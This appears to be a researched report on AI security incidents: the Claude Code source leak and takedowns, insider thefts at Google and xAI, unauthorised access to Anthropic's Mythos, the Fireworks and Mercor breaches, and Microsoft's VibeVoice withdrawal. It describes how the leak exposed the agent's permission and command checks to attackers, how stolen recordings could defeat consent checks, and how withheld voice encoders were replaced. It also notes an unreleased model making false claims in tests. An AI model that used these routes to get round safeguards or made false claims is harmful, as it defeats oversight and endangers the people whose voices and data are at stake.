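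Suno lost a case in Germany in 2026, when a Munich court ruled that it needed a licence from GEMA, which collects royalties for composers and lyricists. The court also found that Suno had obtained training data illegally, according to Pinsent Masons' *Munich court rises to prominence in AI copyright litigation*. GEMA had brought the case before the hack. In the US labels' first case, the court had not yet decided whether the training was fair use. In March 2026 it postponed that stage to 8 January 2027, ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026) reported.

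### How Anthropic published Claude Code

Claude Code is a program that customers install on their own computers. It sends their requests to an Anthropic model and lets the model read files, run commands and change code. Developers call this kind of program a harness. Anthropic leaked the harness's source code, but the model stayed on the company's servers.

Before a company publishes a program like this, it usually runs the code through a tool that packs many files together and shortens the names in them. The result works the same but is hard to read. Developers keep a second file, called a source map, that links the packed version back to the original so they can trace errors. Outsiders who get this file can use it to recover the original code.

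On 31 March 2026 Anthropic released version 2.1.88 of Claude Code with its source map included. The 59.8-megabyte file was available on npm, a public site where developers download software. Chaofan Shou, an intern at Solayer Labs, had announced the discovery on X by 4:23 a.m. New York time, according to VentureBeat. The leaked code came to about 512,000 lines in 1,906 files.

Botmonster Tech's *The Claude Code source leak* (2026) attributes the leak to a single missing line in the package's build settings and reports that the source map contained the code itself. Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026) reports that the map instead pointed to an archive on Anthropic's cloud storage. If so, Anthropic made a second mistake by leaving the archive open to anyone with the address.

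Anthropic called the leak "a release packaging issue caused by human error, not a security breach". It said that the leak had exposed no sensitive customer data or credentials and that the company was taking steps to prevent a repeat. Roy Paz, a researcher at the security company LayerX, told Nolan that someone seemed to have bypassed the normal release checks. Anthropic denied this. If staff did follow the normal procedure, it failed to catch a very large file that should not have been there.

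Anthropic had made a similar mistake in February 2025, when an early version of Claude Code exposed its original source code. The company withdrew that version.

### Takedowns and rewrites

After the 2025 leak, a developer used the exposed code to make OpenAGI, a coding assistant with the login requirement removed. In March 2025 Anthropic (2025) asked GitHub to take OpenAGI down, and GitHub removed 15 repositories. OpenAGI's users still needed a key from Anthropic to reach the model, because the developer could delete the login check that ran on the user's computer but not the key check on Anthropic's servers.

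The 2026 leak spread much further. People made more than 40,000 copies on GitHub before the code came down, according to *Inside Claude Code*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. After Anthropic complained, GitHub disabled more than 8,100 repositories. One belonged to a developer known as Theo, whose copy of a Claude Code repository contained none of the leaked code. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that Gergely Orosz, who writes a technology newsletter, called the takedown an abuse of copyright law. Anthropic then reduced its request to one repository and 96 copies, according to APH Networks' *Anthropic Issues Copyright Takedowns to Scrub Claude Code Leak*.

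In 2022, Anlatan listed individual copies, which risked missing some. Anthropic's first request covered a whole network of linked repositories and affected people who had done nothing wrong.

According to Slashdot, a programmer also used AI tools to rewrite Claude Code's functions in other programming languages, hoping to keep the information available without risking a takedown. The rewrite quickly became popular. Copyright protects the text of a program but not the functions it performs, so a company has a weaker claim against a rewrite than against a copy. The claim would be weaker still if the programmer had never seen the original. A team would once have needed a long time to rewrite half a million lines by hand, but with AI tools it can be done while the takedowns are still going on.

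### What the leak did to Claude Code's protections

The leak exposed the code for Claude Code's prompts for the user's permission, its checks on the commands the agent wants to run, and its measures against distillation. VentureBeat warned that attackers could now study these protections to design projects that trick the agent, and advised users to be careful with unfamiliar code. Paz was also concerned that knowledge of Anthropic's internal systems could help sophisticated attackers get around other safeguards.

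Both warnings came on the day of the leak and described possible future attacks. Outsiders could also have learned much of this without the leaked readable code, which mostly saved them time. Axios noted that every customer already had the packed version of the program and that some developers had reverse-engineered parts of it.

An unrelated attack that morning posed a more immediate danger to some Claude Code users. Hackers had put malware into axios, a widely used software package, and people who installed or updated Claude Code through npm during a period of about three hours may have received it.

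### Comparing the damage

None of the three leaks enabled as much misuse as a leak of weights could have. The Claude Code leak posed the most direct safety risk, because the code contained protections that run on users' computers. The risk from the Microsoft leak depended mainly on whether any keys were left in the code.

Suno's leak seems to have made little difference to what people could do with its service. The company says it blocks requests that name an artist, but the owners of Elvis Presley's rights claim in a November 2026 lawsuit that it still produces songs imitating his voice (Loupia, 2026, *Suno fait l’objet de deux nouvelles plaintes*). If they are right, users could get around that safeguard with ordinary requests, without the source code.

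Anthropic probably lost the most commercially. Claude Code had annualised revenue of $2.5 billion, and competitors could now see how it worked and what Anthropic planned to add, including an assistant that keeps working in the background and a way for the agent to reorganise its memory while the user is away. The code also contained test results in which one version of an unreleased model made false claims 29% to 30% of the time, compared with 16.7% for an earlier version, according to VentureBeat. Axios nevertheless concluded that the leak would not sink the company.

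Suno faced the greatest legal risk. The leak added little to the record labels' case, but it gave other rights holders specific figures to investigate, and the loss of customer data led to new lawsuits.

The damage to reputation is harder to judge. Anthropic presents itself as unusually careful about safety, but days before the Claude Code leak it had accidentally left nearly 3,000 other files open to the public, including a draft announcement of a powerful new model. Suno had to explain why its customers first heard of the breach from a news site. Still, the music company BMG signed a licensing deal with Suno on 12 August, less than a month after the story broke.

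With older speech software, a source code leak could expose the whole product. DECtalk, a speech engine that the Digital Equipment Corporation launched in the 1980s, turns text into sounds using rules that programmers wrote, not weights learned from recordings, so anyone with the code can make it speak. One of its developers shared the code in 2015, and hobbyists have since built versions for modern computers. This posed little risk, because DECtalk has only a few robotic preset voices and cannot copy a person's voice from a recording.

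## Losses through insiders and suppliers

An employee who decides to take files already has a company login, while the intruders at Microsoft and Suno first had to take over an employee's account. Other firms often have some access too, such as contractors that prepare training data, cloud companies that rent computers to the developer, and customers that test a model before its release. Mistral's miqu leaked in 2024 through an employee of one such customer.

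### Linwei Ding and Google's data-centre documents

Google hired Linwei Ding in 2019 to work on software for the data centres where it trains and runs AI models. His job was to make graphics chips work efficiently, so Google let him see confidential documents about its chips, machines and software.

According to the US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), Ding periodically uploaded these documents, more than 1,000 files in total, to a personal Google Cloud account from 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023. He copied their contents into Apple's Notes program on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded those, which prosecutors said helped him avoid immediate detection. Software that looks for the hashes of confidential files would also miss such copies.

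The documents described Google's own AI chips, its systems of graphics chips, a custom network card and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. The charges did not involve model weights. A competitor could have used the files to design a better data centre, but not to run Google's Gemini models.

Less than a month after the first upload, the head of Rongshu, a young Chinese company, emailed Ding about a job as its chief technology officer, at about $14,800 a month. By May 2023 Ding had founded his own company in China, Zhisuan, which planned to build software for managing large groups of AI chips. That November he sent colleagues a document that mentioned their experience with Google's platform and added, "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". He did not tell Google about either company.

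Google first caught Ding uploading files in early December 2023, while he was in China. On 8 December he told a Google investigator that he had wanted evidence of his own work and did not intend to leave. He signed a statement that he had permanently deleted all his copies, and did not mention the 1,000 earlier files. He resigned on 26 December. The US Department of Justice's press release *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* says he downloaded the stolen documents to his own computer less than two weeks before resigning, which would have been after he signed the statement.

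On 29 December Google's security staff received a tip about Ding's activities in Beijing, The Wire China reports. They learned that he had presented himself as Zhisuan's chief executive at an investor conference a month earlier. Google then cut off his access, locked his laptop and searched his network activity logs. It found the files he had taken in 2022 and 2023 only then, 19 months after the first upload. The FBI searched his home on 6 January 2024, the day before he was due to fly to Beijing on a one-way ticket.

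Google had been logging employees' transfers to services such as Google Drive all along. A full search of Ding's records on 8 December would probably have revealed the earlier uploads three weeks sooner. Google seems to have relied on his signed statement instead.

Google also had software that compared where employees scanned their door badges with where they logged in. Security footage showed a colleague scanning Ding's badge on three days in December when Ding was in China. The colleague told Google that Ding had asked for this. The scans made Ding appear to be at the office, but they could also have triggered an alert if he logged in from China on the same days.

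### What the courts decided about Ding

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. The espionage charges required proof that he intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government. Judge Vince Chhabria found too little evidence of this and threw out the espionage convictions in August but upheld those for theft, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026).

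Much of the evidence about Ding's plans dated from late 2023, months after the main uploads had stopped. Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of Chinese economic espionage charges* quotes Judge Chhabria as saying it was very hard to infer what Ding intended in April from what he did in September or October. The judge also found the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

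Ding's lawyer told the jury that Ding had never used the documents, passed them on or tried to sell them, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). The theft convictions are consistent with this claim, because they establish that Ding stole trade secrets but not whether any Chinese company received them.

Each theft count carried a maximum of ten years in prison. Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, reports that on 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one year minus a day in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution. According to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*, the US State Department imposed sanctions on Ding's business network in October, while he was appealing his conviction. Hess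 (2026), in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*, reports that the sanctions covered five Chinese entities.

### Xuechen Li and xAI's code

The evidence against Xuechen Li is much less settled. Li was one of the first 20 or so engineers at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and helped develop its Grok model. xAI sued him in August 2025.

xAI's *Complaint* (2025) accuses Li of copying confidential files from his work laptop to personal storage on 25 July. On the same day, he received the last of about $7 million from selling xAI shares. He allegedly renamed and compressed the files before uploading them, and deleted his browser history and system logs. He resigned three days later, having already accepted a job at OpenAI.

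xAI had confronted Li by mid-August, about two weeks after his last day. It says he confessed in a handwritten note and in meetings on 14 and 15 August, with his lawyer present. Li later handed over devices and gave xAI permission to search them, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says*. But xAI complained that he had changed the password to an important account on 11 August, and that it had found other accounts he had not disclosed.

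These accusations leave it unclear whether Li took any model weights. The company counts weights among its trade secrets, along with training data and tuning methods, but that is a general list of what it wants to protect. Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025) describes the accusation as theft of the "entire code base". Grok can answer in speech, and Li had access to every part of xAI's technology, so a complete copy of the code might have included speech software. Running Grok's voice would still have required the weights.

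xAI also claims in its complaint that the files could save a competitor billions of dollars and years of work. A company suing over stolen secrets has good reason to stress their value, and xAI had not shown that any competitor used the files.

On 2 September Judge Rita Lin granted a temporary restraining order, a short-term measure to prevent harm while a case continues. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2025) required Li to surrender his devices and accounts for up to 14 days so that examiners could find and delete xAI's files. It also barred him from working on generative AI at OpenAI or another competitor until xAI confirmed the deletion. Li's lawyer worried that some of these demands could force Li to incriminate himself in a possible criminal case. The judge let Li object on that ground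 and postponed a decision on the question.

The order was not a ruling on whether Li had broken the law. It also could not guarantee that every copy would be deleted, because examiners can search only the devices and accounts they know about.

In a separate case, xAI accused OpenAI of obtaining its secrets through former employees. Judge Lin dismissed the first version of the lawsuit in February 2026 and permanently dismissed the second on 15 June. Reuters' *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that she ruled xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced Li to reveal confidential information or that OpenAI's engineers knew he might have done so. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) reports her reasoning that asking a new employee about past work is not the same as encouraging theft. The ruling did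 not decide whether Li himself took the code.

Both engineers signed promises not to keep company files. Ding signed his statement after Google caught him, and Li signed a termination certificate on 1 August, a week after the alleged copying. Such documents help an employer in court, but they don't stop someone who is willing to lie from keeping files.

### How outsiders reached Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding security flaws in software. Anthropic thought it too dangerous for general release and gave it to about 40 companies, including Microsoft, Apple and Google, so that they could strengthen their defences first.

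A small group in a private Discord chat gained access to Anthropic's Mythos model on the day it was announced, according to *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), a Fortune article that draws on Bloomberg's reporting. One member was an Anthropic contractor or worked for one, and so already had some access. The group then guessed where to find the model, using information about Anthropic's past practices that other hackers had obtained from Mercor, a company that supplies training data.

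Despite the headline, the article describes unauthorised access to Mythos rather than a leak. It reports no copying of the model's weights. The group sent requests to the model while it was still running on computers controlled by Anthropic or its suppliers, so Anthropic could end the access by closing the account or moving the model.

Anthropic could cut the group off only once it knew about them. According to Bloomberg, the group had used the model continuously and still had access when the story came out later in April. Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of access through a supplier's systems.

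Closing an account also leaves intruders with any answers they have saved. The group had reportedly not used Mythos for cyberattacks, but a different group could have collected a list of security flaws and exploited them later. Mozilla used a preview of Mythos to find and fix 271 flaws in its Firefox browser, which suggests how much someone might learn from brief access. An intruder at a voice-cloning company could similarly keep every clip they generated.

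David Lindner, chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Fortune that thousands of people across the approved companies probably had access to Mythos, so something like this "was bound to happen". That is persuasive, since each new user adds an account that someone can steal or share. He also concluded that if a random online group could get in, China already had. This is a guess, because although a government could recruit a contractor too, the Discord group's success does not show that one did.

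Criminals also take over companies' access to language models, often with stolen keys, and resell it, a practice Google's security researchers call "LLMjacking". Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, reports that some victims incurred more than $100,000 in fraudulent charges in a single day, and that the total at some organisations reached $1 million before anyone cut off the intruders. A large bill alerts the victim, but the Mythos group had every reason to keep its use modest.

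### Two breaches at Fireworks AI

In October 2026, attackers twice breached Fireworks AI, which runs models for more than 10,000 other companies. Customers can use open-weight models on its computers or supply their own data and models.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 6 October | Fireworks discovers the first breach |
| 23 October | Criminals attack a cloud provider that hosts Fireworks' development machines |
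| 24 October | The attackers reach those machines through the provider and run a program on them |
| 2 November | Fireworks notifies the software company Notion, which disconnects and deletes its data from Fireworks |
| 6 November | Fireworks tells Notion that attackers may have accessed customer data |
| 9 November | Fireworks publishes details of both breaches |

In the first breach, someone used Fireworks' internal credentials to get into some customers' accounts. Fireworks linked the attack to a known criminal group and said the attack had affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" in a limited set of accounts, according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). Secrets here are passwords, keys and similar credentials, which the attackers could try on other systems.

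"Incomplete models" could mean weights from unfinished training runs, or only some of the files a model needs. How useful they are to a thief depends on what is missing. Companies often adapt an open-weight model by training a small set of additional weights on top of it. A thief who took only the additional weights could download the rest legally. The missing parts would be much harder to replace if a customer had designed and trained the model from scratch.

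The second breach exposed internal data, invoices, datasets and other AI-related files. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg (in an article republished by Claims Journal) that the breach involved tens of thousands of files, some with customer data.

Notion, which makes software for notes and documents, ran open-weight models for its users through Fireworks. It also used Fireworks to sort AI conversations by type for Insights, a feature that shows customers how they use AI. The attackers accessed chat transcripts from fewer than 1% of Notion's workspaces, and most of the transcripts could not be linked to a particular person or organisation, according to *Notion Customer Data Compromised in Fireworks AI Hack* (Arghire, 2026). Notion turned off Insights and stopped running open-weight models through Fireworks.

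Notion acted on the day Fireworks contacted it, nine days after the attackers had reached the development machines. The people who wrote the stolen conversations had dealt only with Notion, and many had probably never heard of Fireworks or its cloud provider.

### The Mercor breach

Mercor recruits doctors, lawyers, programmers and other specialists to write and check training material for AI companies. Applicants commonly do a video interview with Mercor's AI software and prove their identity. The company therefore has recordings of many people's voices, together with their names and identity documents.

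In spring 2026 attackers added malicious code to LiteLLM, a program that passes requests to AI models, and Mercor said it was one of thousands of companies affected. A group calling itself Lapsus$, the name also used by the hackers who stole the Cortana code, then claimed to have about four terabytes of Mercor's data, reportedly including video interviews and identity documents. A sample the group shared reportedly contained two videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI software, which would mean the group had at least some recorded speech.

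Plaintiffs in a class action put the number of people affected at more than 40,000. Neither this figure nor the amount of data the extortionists claimed to have stolen reliably shows how many voices were stolen, because both groups benefit from a high number and some people may have lost only contact details.

The breach also mattered to Mercor's customers, because a training-data contractor learns what its customers want their models to do and how they test those models. Meta reportedly paused its work with the company. Information from Mercor helped the Discord group find Anthropic's Mythos, so a breach at one supplier contributed to unauthorised access through another.

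Voice recordings had leaked before. In 2017 the maker of CloudPets, internet-connected soft toys, left about two million voice messages between children and their families exposed online. In 2019 a contractor who reviewed recordings from Google's voice assistant gave more than 1,000 of them to the Belgian broadcaster VRT. The contractor wanted to reveal a privacy problem, but a thief in the same job could have taken the same files.

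### Why stolen recordings matter for cloning

A person with a stolen recording doesn't need a leaked model, because anyone can download open-weight models that clone voices.

Recorded job interviews are especially suitable for voice cloning. An applicant who talks for half of a 20-minute interview provides ten minutes of speech, 30 times the 20 seconds that worked well in the Turkish system Alania-2. A thief could pick out the clearest passage or use the whole recording to fine-tune a model. Most of the speech would come from one person in a fairly quiet room, with little of the music and background noise found in many online videos.

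A stolen voice recording is more dangerous when other files identify the speaker. Without them, it is of little use for impersonating a particular person, for example in a fraudulent phone call. A recording stolen from a hiring company may come with the speaker's name, employer, address and passport, which help the thief choose a target and answer security questions.

Some of those affected had already put hours of their speech online in podcasts or lectures, so the theft gave an attacker little new audio of them. People who had never published a recording lost more, and they cannot replace their voice as they would a stolen password. An adult's voice usually changes slowly, so a recording that was too short or noisy for voice cloning when stolen may become usable as models improve.

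Stolen recordings can also help someone attack a vendor's consent check. A thief could use a public model to clone the victim's voice, generate the spoken consent statement that Microsoft requires, and submit it with the genuine recordings. Whether this worked would depend on how well the vendor detects synthetic speech.

Customers may still be at risk if a voice company deletes their recordings to protect them and keeps only the numbers its voice encoder produces. A speech generator uses those numbers to reproduce the voice, so someone who stole them might be able to do the same with a compatible generator. For a system like Voxtral, whose generator is public but whose encoder is not, a leak of customers' encoded voices could let outsiders imitate those customers without the encoder.

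### What the companies could have prevented

Google had the best chance of stopping its loss because it controlled Ding's laptop and the network, kept records of his uploads and could have blocked transfers to personal accounts. Li also allegedly copied files from a company laptop, so xAI had similar options. Neither company could have stopped an engineer from remembering a design and describing it to a new employer, but a few remembered ideas are worth less than 1,000 files.

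If Anthropic had required separate permission for the model itself, guessing Mythos's location would not have been enough to gain access. An approved user could still have shared a screen or run a friend's requests. Anthropic could have looked for unusual activity, but a few curious people asking ordinary questions may be hard to tell from legitimate testers.

Notion could not fix Fireworks' systems or those of its cloud provider, but it could choose its suppliers carefully, send them less data and have them delete it sooner. Mercor's customers had the same choices about the projects they shared, but not about the interviews, which Mercor collected for its own hiring. Even if a voice-cloning vendor's own servers were secure, someone could steal speakers' voices from an outside firm it hired to record them.

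## A voice model withdrawn after release: Microsoft VibeVoice

A thief with recordings like those reportedly stolen from Mercor would still need a model that can clone voices. In August 2025 Microsoft released one for free, a speech model for making podcasts called VibeVoice. Within two weeks it removed the code and the larger of the model's two versions because of how people were using them. By then strangers already had copies, the same problem Meta had in 2023, although VibeVoice was not leaked.

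### What Microsoft released

VibeVoice-TTS (text-to-speech) turns a script into a conversation between up to four speakers. The user supplies a reference recording for each speaker and marks who says which lines. The model can generate up to 90 minutes of speech in one go, according to *VibeVoice Technical Report* (Peng, Yu and colleagues, 2025).

That length depends on heavy compression. VibeVoice's voice encoder, which Microsoft calls an acoustic tokenizer, reduces speech to 7.5 frames per second, so 90 minutes takes up 40,500 frames. The researchers estimate that two frames of speech correspond to about one word or word fragment, so the script adds roughly 20,000 of those. The combined total of about 61,000 just fits within the 65,536 items the model can handle at once. At the 12.5 frames per second that Mistral's Voxtral uses, the speech alone would not fit.

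Microsoft published a smaller version on 25 August and a larger one the next day. Their names, 1.5B and 7B, refer to the billions of weights in the language model at the core of each. The larger version could generate only about 45 minutes of speech, but it sounded better and imitated voices more closely. Microsoft asked 24 people to rate eight generated conversations on a five-point scale, and used software to measure how closely each system matched the reference voices:

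| System | Average listener score | Voice similarity |
|---|---|---|
| VibeVoice, larger version | 3.76 | 0.692 |
| Google Gemini 2.5 Pro (preview) | 3.66 | Not measured |
| VibeVoice, smaller version | 3.54 | 0.548 |
| ElevenLabs v3 (alpha) | 3.40 | 0.623 |
| Higgs Audio V2 | 2.99 | 0.543 |
| Sesame CSM | 2.89 | 0.685 |

The researchers could not measure Gemini's similarity because it did not accept reference recordings. Individual ratings varied by about a point, so VibeVoice's small lead over Gemini may be due to chance. Its lead over ElevenLabs is more convincing, although Microsoft ran the test itself and used only eight conversations. Microsoft had given away a model that could compete with a leading vendor's, at least for podcasts.

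A fraudster would probably want a few convincing sentences for a phone call rather than a long podcast. The smaller version of VibeVoice scored 0.689 for similarity on a separate test of short English clips. Several other systems scored about the same, including MaskGCT at 0.714.

### The safeguards Microsoft described

Peng and colleagues warned that people could use VibeVoice for impersonation, fraud and disinformation, but their report described no technical protection against this. Microsoft's model card, the page that introduces a model on Hugging Face, survives in Vladiussion's re-upload of *VibeVoice* and lists three protections. Microsoft said it had added a spoken disclaimer, such as "This segment was generated by AI", and an inaudible watermark to every audio file. It also said it logged hashes of users' requests to look for patterns of abuse, and would publish statistics every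 quarter. Microsoft's *VibeVoice 1.5B*, the card for the smaller version, lists the same three protections.

The log presumably covered only the demo Microsoft hosted, not downloaded copies. If Microsoft kept only the hashes, it could detect someone sending the same request repeatedly but could not read the request.

It is less clear how the disclaimer and watermark worked. The person behind *vibevoice-models*, a collection of copies, claims that the weights contain all three measures. This cannot be true of the log, because weights cannot record anything. The technical report's account of the training mentions neither the disclaimer nor the watermark, so it doesn't support the claim about them. If separate code added them, users could skip that code.

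In the card, Microsoft also limited the model to research and banned cloning a real person's voice without explicit, recorded consent, even for satire. But it released VibeVoice under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and redistribute the work as long as they keep the copyright notice. The card described the banned uses as not "licensed", which conflicts with the licence, so Microsoft might have had trouble enforcing the ban in court.

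### The withdrawal

On 4 September Microsoft deleted VibeVoice's GitHub repository and the larger version's weights, according to *VibeVoice* (2025), a backup of the code on the Python software-sharing site PyPI. The next day Microsoft restored the repository without the code and said it had found people using the tool "in ways inconsistent with the stated intent", and had disabled the repository "until we are confident that out-of-scope use is no longer possible".

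Microsoft could hardly meet that condition for a model that strangers were running on their own computers. Its promise to bring the code back was still there in December, but the company later reworded it. In the news log in *VibeVoice* (2025), Microsoft now states only that it removed the code.

The statement did not describe the uses that had prompted the withdrawal. Because Microsoft had limited the model to research, its wording could cover anything from a fraudulent phone call to a harmless commercial audiobook. The model card's list of out-of-scope uses included generating background music. Microsoft used stronger language in *VibeVoice-TTS*, its instructions for the model. By April 2026 the installation section read "Disabled due to widespread misuse", and a September 2026 copy had the same words. Neither version gave examples. Microsoft may have learned of more cases after its first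 statement, or someone may have summarised the old ones more bluntly.

Microsoft had withdrawn a model before, in 2024, when its researchers published the language model WizardLM 2 and deleted it a few hours later because they had missed a required test for toxic output. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* reports that several people had already downloaded it and that it soon spread across the internet. VibeVoice had been public for ten days, so people had far more time to copy it.

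### What stayed available

The code was easy to save. The backup on PyPI takes up about 80 kilobytes, less than a typical phone photo. The person who made the backup copied the code about two days before Microsoft deleted it. Volunteers also continued developing the code in their own version on GitHub, called vibevoice-community.

Microsoft had planned to publish example training code for VibeVoice but had not done so when it withdrew the model. The developer who made the PyPI backup announced on 6 September that unofficial training code was coming, and the volunteer version later included it. Users can fine-tune VibeVoice with this code for a new language or a particular voice. Outsiders therefore had more ways to adapt the model after the withdrawal than before it.

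The larger version's weights reappeared on Hugging Face at about the time Microsoft deleted them. By 11 September, two copies uploaded by the user aoi-ot had 18,200 and about 1,400 downloads. One person or automated system can account for many of these downloads.

More copies followed. The uploader of *VibeVoice 7B* believed that the licence allowed redistribution and told any rights holder who disagreed to send Hugging Face a copyright complaint. Meta and Anthropic had used such complaints against copies of LLaMA and Claude Code, but Microsoft had given everyone permission to share VibeVoice. In August 2026 the larger version was also available as *VibeVoice-7B-hf (Transformers-compatible version)*, which Eric Bezzam had adapted to work with Transformers, Hugging Face's widely used software for running models. Another copy, Vladiussion's, had only three downloads in a month.

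Microsoft never removed the smaller version's weights. In August 2026 they were still on its Hugging Face page, *VibeVoice-1.5B*, as a 5.41-gigabyte download. At two bytes per weight, that is about 2.7 billion weights, roughly the combined size of the language model, the voice encoder and the other audio parts. The download therefore seems to contain everything needed to clone a voice except the code. A developer called cstr offered replacement software "with voice cloning" in a discussion post on the same page, *GGUF + pure-C++ runtime in CrispASR*.

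Microsoft's researchers also continued to promote the work. In *VibeVoice*, a paper for a leading machine-learning conference, Peng, Yu and colleagues (2026) still said that the code and weights were available on GitHub. According to their conference poster, about 40,000 people had starred, or bookmarked, the repository by March 2026. Some of them were probably more interested in the newer models Microsoft had added there, including one that transcribes speech.

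### The real-time model of December 2025

On 3 December Microsoft released VibeVoice-Realtime-0.5B, a smaller model that starts producing speech about 0.3 seconds after it receives text. It handles one speaker at a time and can generate about ten minutes of speech.

The August models could encode anyone's recording. For the new model, Microsoft encoded a set of voices itself and published the results without the encoder, so users could choose one of those voices but could not add one from a recording. Microsoft (2025) said it did this to reduce the risk of deepfakes and make the model respond faster. It asked anyone who needed a custom voice to contact the team, which gave it a chance to ask who the speaker was and whether they had agreed. Later that month, it added experimental voices in nine other languages and 11 more in English.

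Microsoft's card for the new model, *VibeVoice Realtime 0.5B*, lists the missing encoder first among the safeguards, followed by the disclaimer and the watermark. It drops the August card's mention of a log of requests and adds a rule against disabling the safeguards.

The new model's speech generator can still imitate voices. In Microsoft's tests, it scored 0.633 for similarity on short English clips, not far below the smaller August model's 0.689. But while the August model remains on Microsoft's site, someone who wants to clone a voice has little reason to replace the new model's missing encoder.

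Despite the restriction, Hugging Face recorded 268,239 downloads of the real-time model in the month to early March 2026. Many developers apparently wanted a fast, natural voice and did not need to choose whose it was. Microsoft could probably have withheld the August model's encoder from the start and still served many of the model's users.

### Did the withdrawal achieve anything?

Critics of the withdrawal argue that removing a model is pointless once other people have copies. The VibeVoice case mostly supports them. The larger version was back on Hugging Face almost immediately, the licence allowed it to stay there, and anyone determined to misuse it could find it with a web search. Withdrawals may also lead enthusiasts to save every new model as soon as it appears, as some users advised each other to do after this one.

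Defenders reply that most people are not so determined. Someone who wants to play a prank may give up if the official link is dead, or if the model needs software they don't know how to install. Microsoft also disabled its online demonstration, which had let people try VibeVoice without a powerful computer. These changes seem to have made the model harder to use. People on the smaller version's page complained about the missing code, and others could not run the model because Transformers did not recognise it.

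Defenders also point out that a withdrawn model no longer gets support or updates from its developer. This mattered less for VibeVoice because volunteers took over the work. By 4 December, the day after Microsoft released its real-time model, they had added it to their version. Losing updates can also reduce safety. A developer that still publishes the code can add a better watermark to the next version, which will reach people who install the latest release. Microsoft gave up that option for the August models.

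The withdrawal probably stopped some casual misuse in the first few weeks and made little difference after that. Microsoft also weakened its case that misuse justified removing the code, because the smaller version, which it left online, can clone voices from the same kind of recording.

This assessment could change if Microsoft disclosed which version people had misused, how they had used it, and whether they had run it themselves or used the online demonstration. If most of the abuse came through the demonstration, closing it may have helped a great deal. Microsoft could publish these details in the quarterly statistics it promised.

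Researchers could also collect fake recordings from before and after September 2025 and check them for VibeVoice's watermark, though this would work only if the watermark was present and had survived editing. A fall in the number of VibeVoice recordings would support the defenders only if recordings from other cloning models did not rise by a similar amount, since such a rise may mean that people switched to another model.

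Neither Microsoft nor the people who host copies of VibeVoice have publicly linked it to a particular fraud. As with LLaMA, this is only weak evidence that no harm occurred, especially since the victim of a fake phone call rarely has a recording of it. Microsoft said its watermark would let others verify that a clip came from VibeVoice, but it gave them a contact address instead of a public tool, so an investigator with a suspicious recording would probably have to ask Microsoft to check it.

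## Voice models released without the cloning part

ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, published its speech model MegaTTS 3 without the voice encoder in March 2025, nine months before Microsoft did the same with its real-time VibeVoice model. Kyutai, a non-profit research lab in Paris, also withheld the encoder when it released Kyutai TTS in July 2025, as did Mistral with Voxtral TTS in March 2026. Each model speaks in a set of prepared voices but cannot copy a new one without the encoder. About four months after ByteDance's release, outsiders were sharing a replacement for its encoder.

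### Why a missing encoder should prevent cloning

A developer can run the encoder on a few chosen speakers, publish the resulting numbers as voice files and withhold the encoder, as Microsoft did with its real-time model. Users can load these files but cannot make new ones for other people, such as a politician or a neighbour.

Guessing the right numbers is hopeless, as the figures in *Voxtral TTS* show. In each frame of Voxtral's audio, the content number has 8,192 possible values and each of the 36 sound numbers has 21. One second of speech therefore contains

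12.5 × (log₂ 8,192 + 36 × log₂ 21) ≈ 2,140 bits

of information, and a three-second reference contains about 6,400. That allows for 2 to the power of 6,400 different references, so nobody will find a particular person's voice by trying them at random. The protection lasts until someone builds another program that does the encoder's job.

Withholding the encoder also makes fine-tuning, the other common way to clone a voice, harder. Mistral trained Voxtral by comparing the numbers the model predicted with those the encoder produced from real speech. Without the encoder, an outsider can't prepare new recordings in the same way.

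Even a perfect version of this safeguard would prevent only some kinds of misuse. A fraudster impersonating someone's daughter needs her voice, but one claiming to call from a bank can use any preset voice. The safeguard also does not protect the people whose voices the presets reproduce, because anyone can now use those voices to say anything. Developers cannot recall the voice files or the model weights after releasing them.

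### How the three releases differed

| | MegaTTS 3 | Kyutai TTS | Voxtral TTS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released | 22 March 2025 | 3 July 2025 | 26 March 2026 |
| Number of weights | 0.45 billion in the main part | 1.8 billion | About 4 billion |
| Length of reference recording | Up to 24 seconds | 10 seconds | 3 to 30 seconds |
| Stated reason for the restriction | "Security issues" | Preventing abuse and cloning without consent | None |
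| Official way to add a voice | Send ByteDance a recording | Donate a voice to Kyutai | Upload a recording to Mistral's service |

ByteDance advertised "ultra high-quality voice cloning" in its introduction to MegaTTS 3 and offered to process recordings that users sent in. On the model's Hugging Face page, it said it would verify that the recordings were "free from safety issues" before uploading the finished voice files. The offer was meant for researchers, who often need to test a model on a standard set of recordings.

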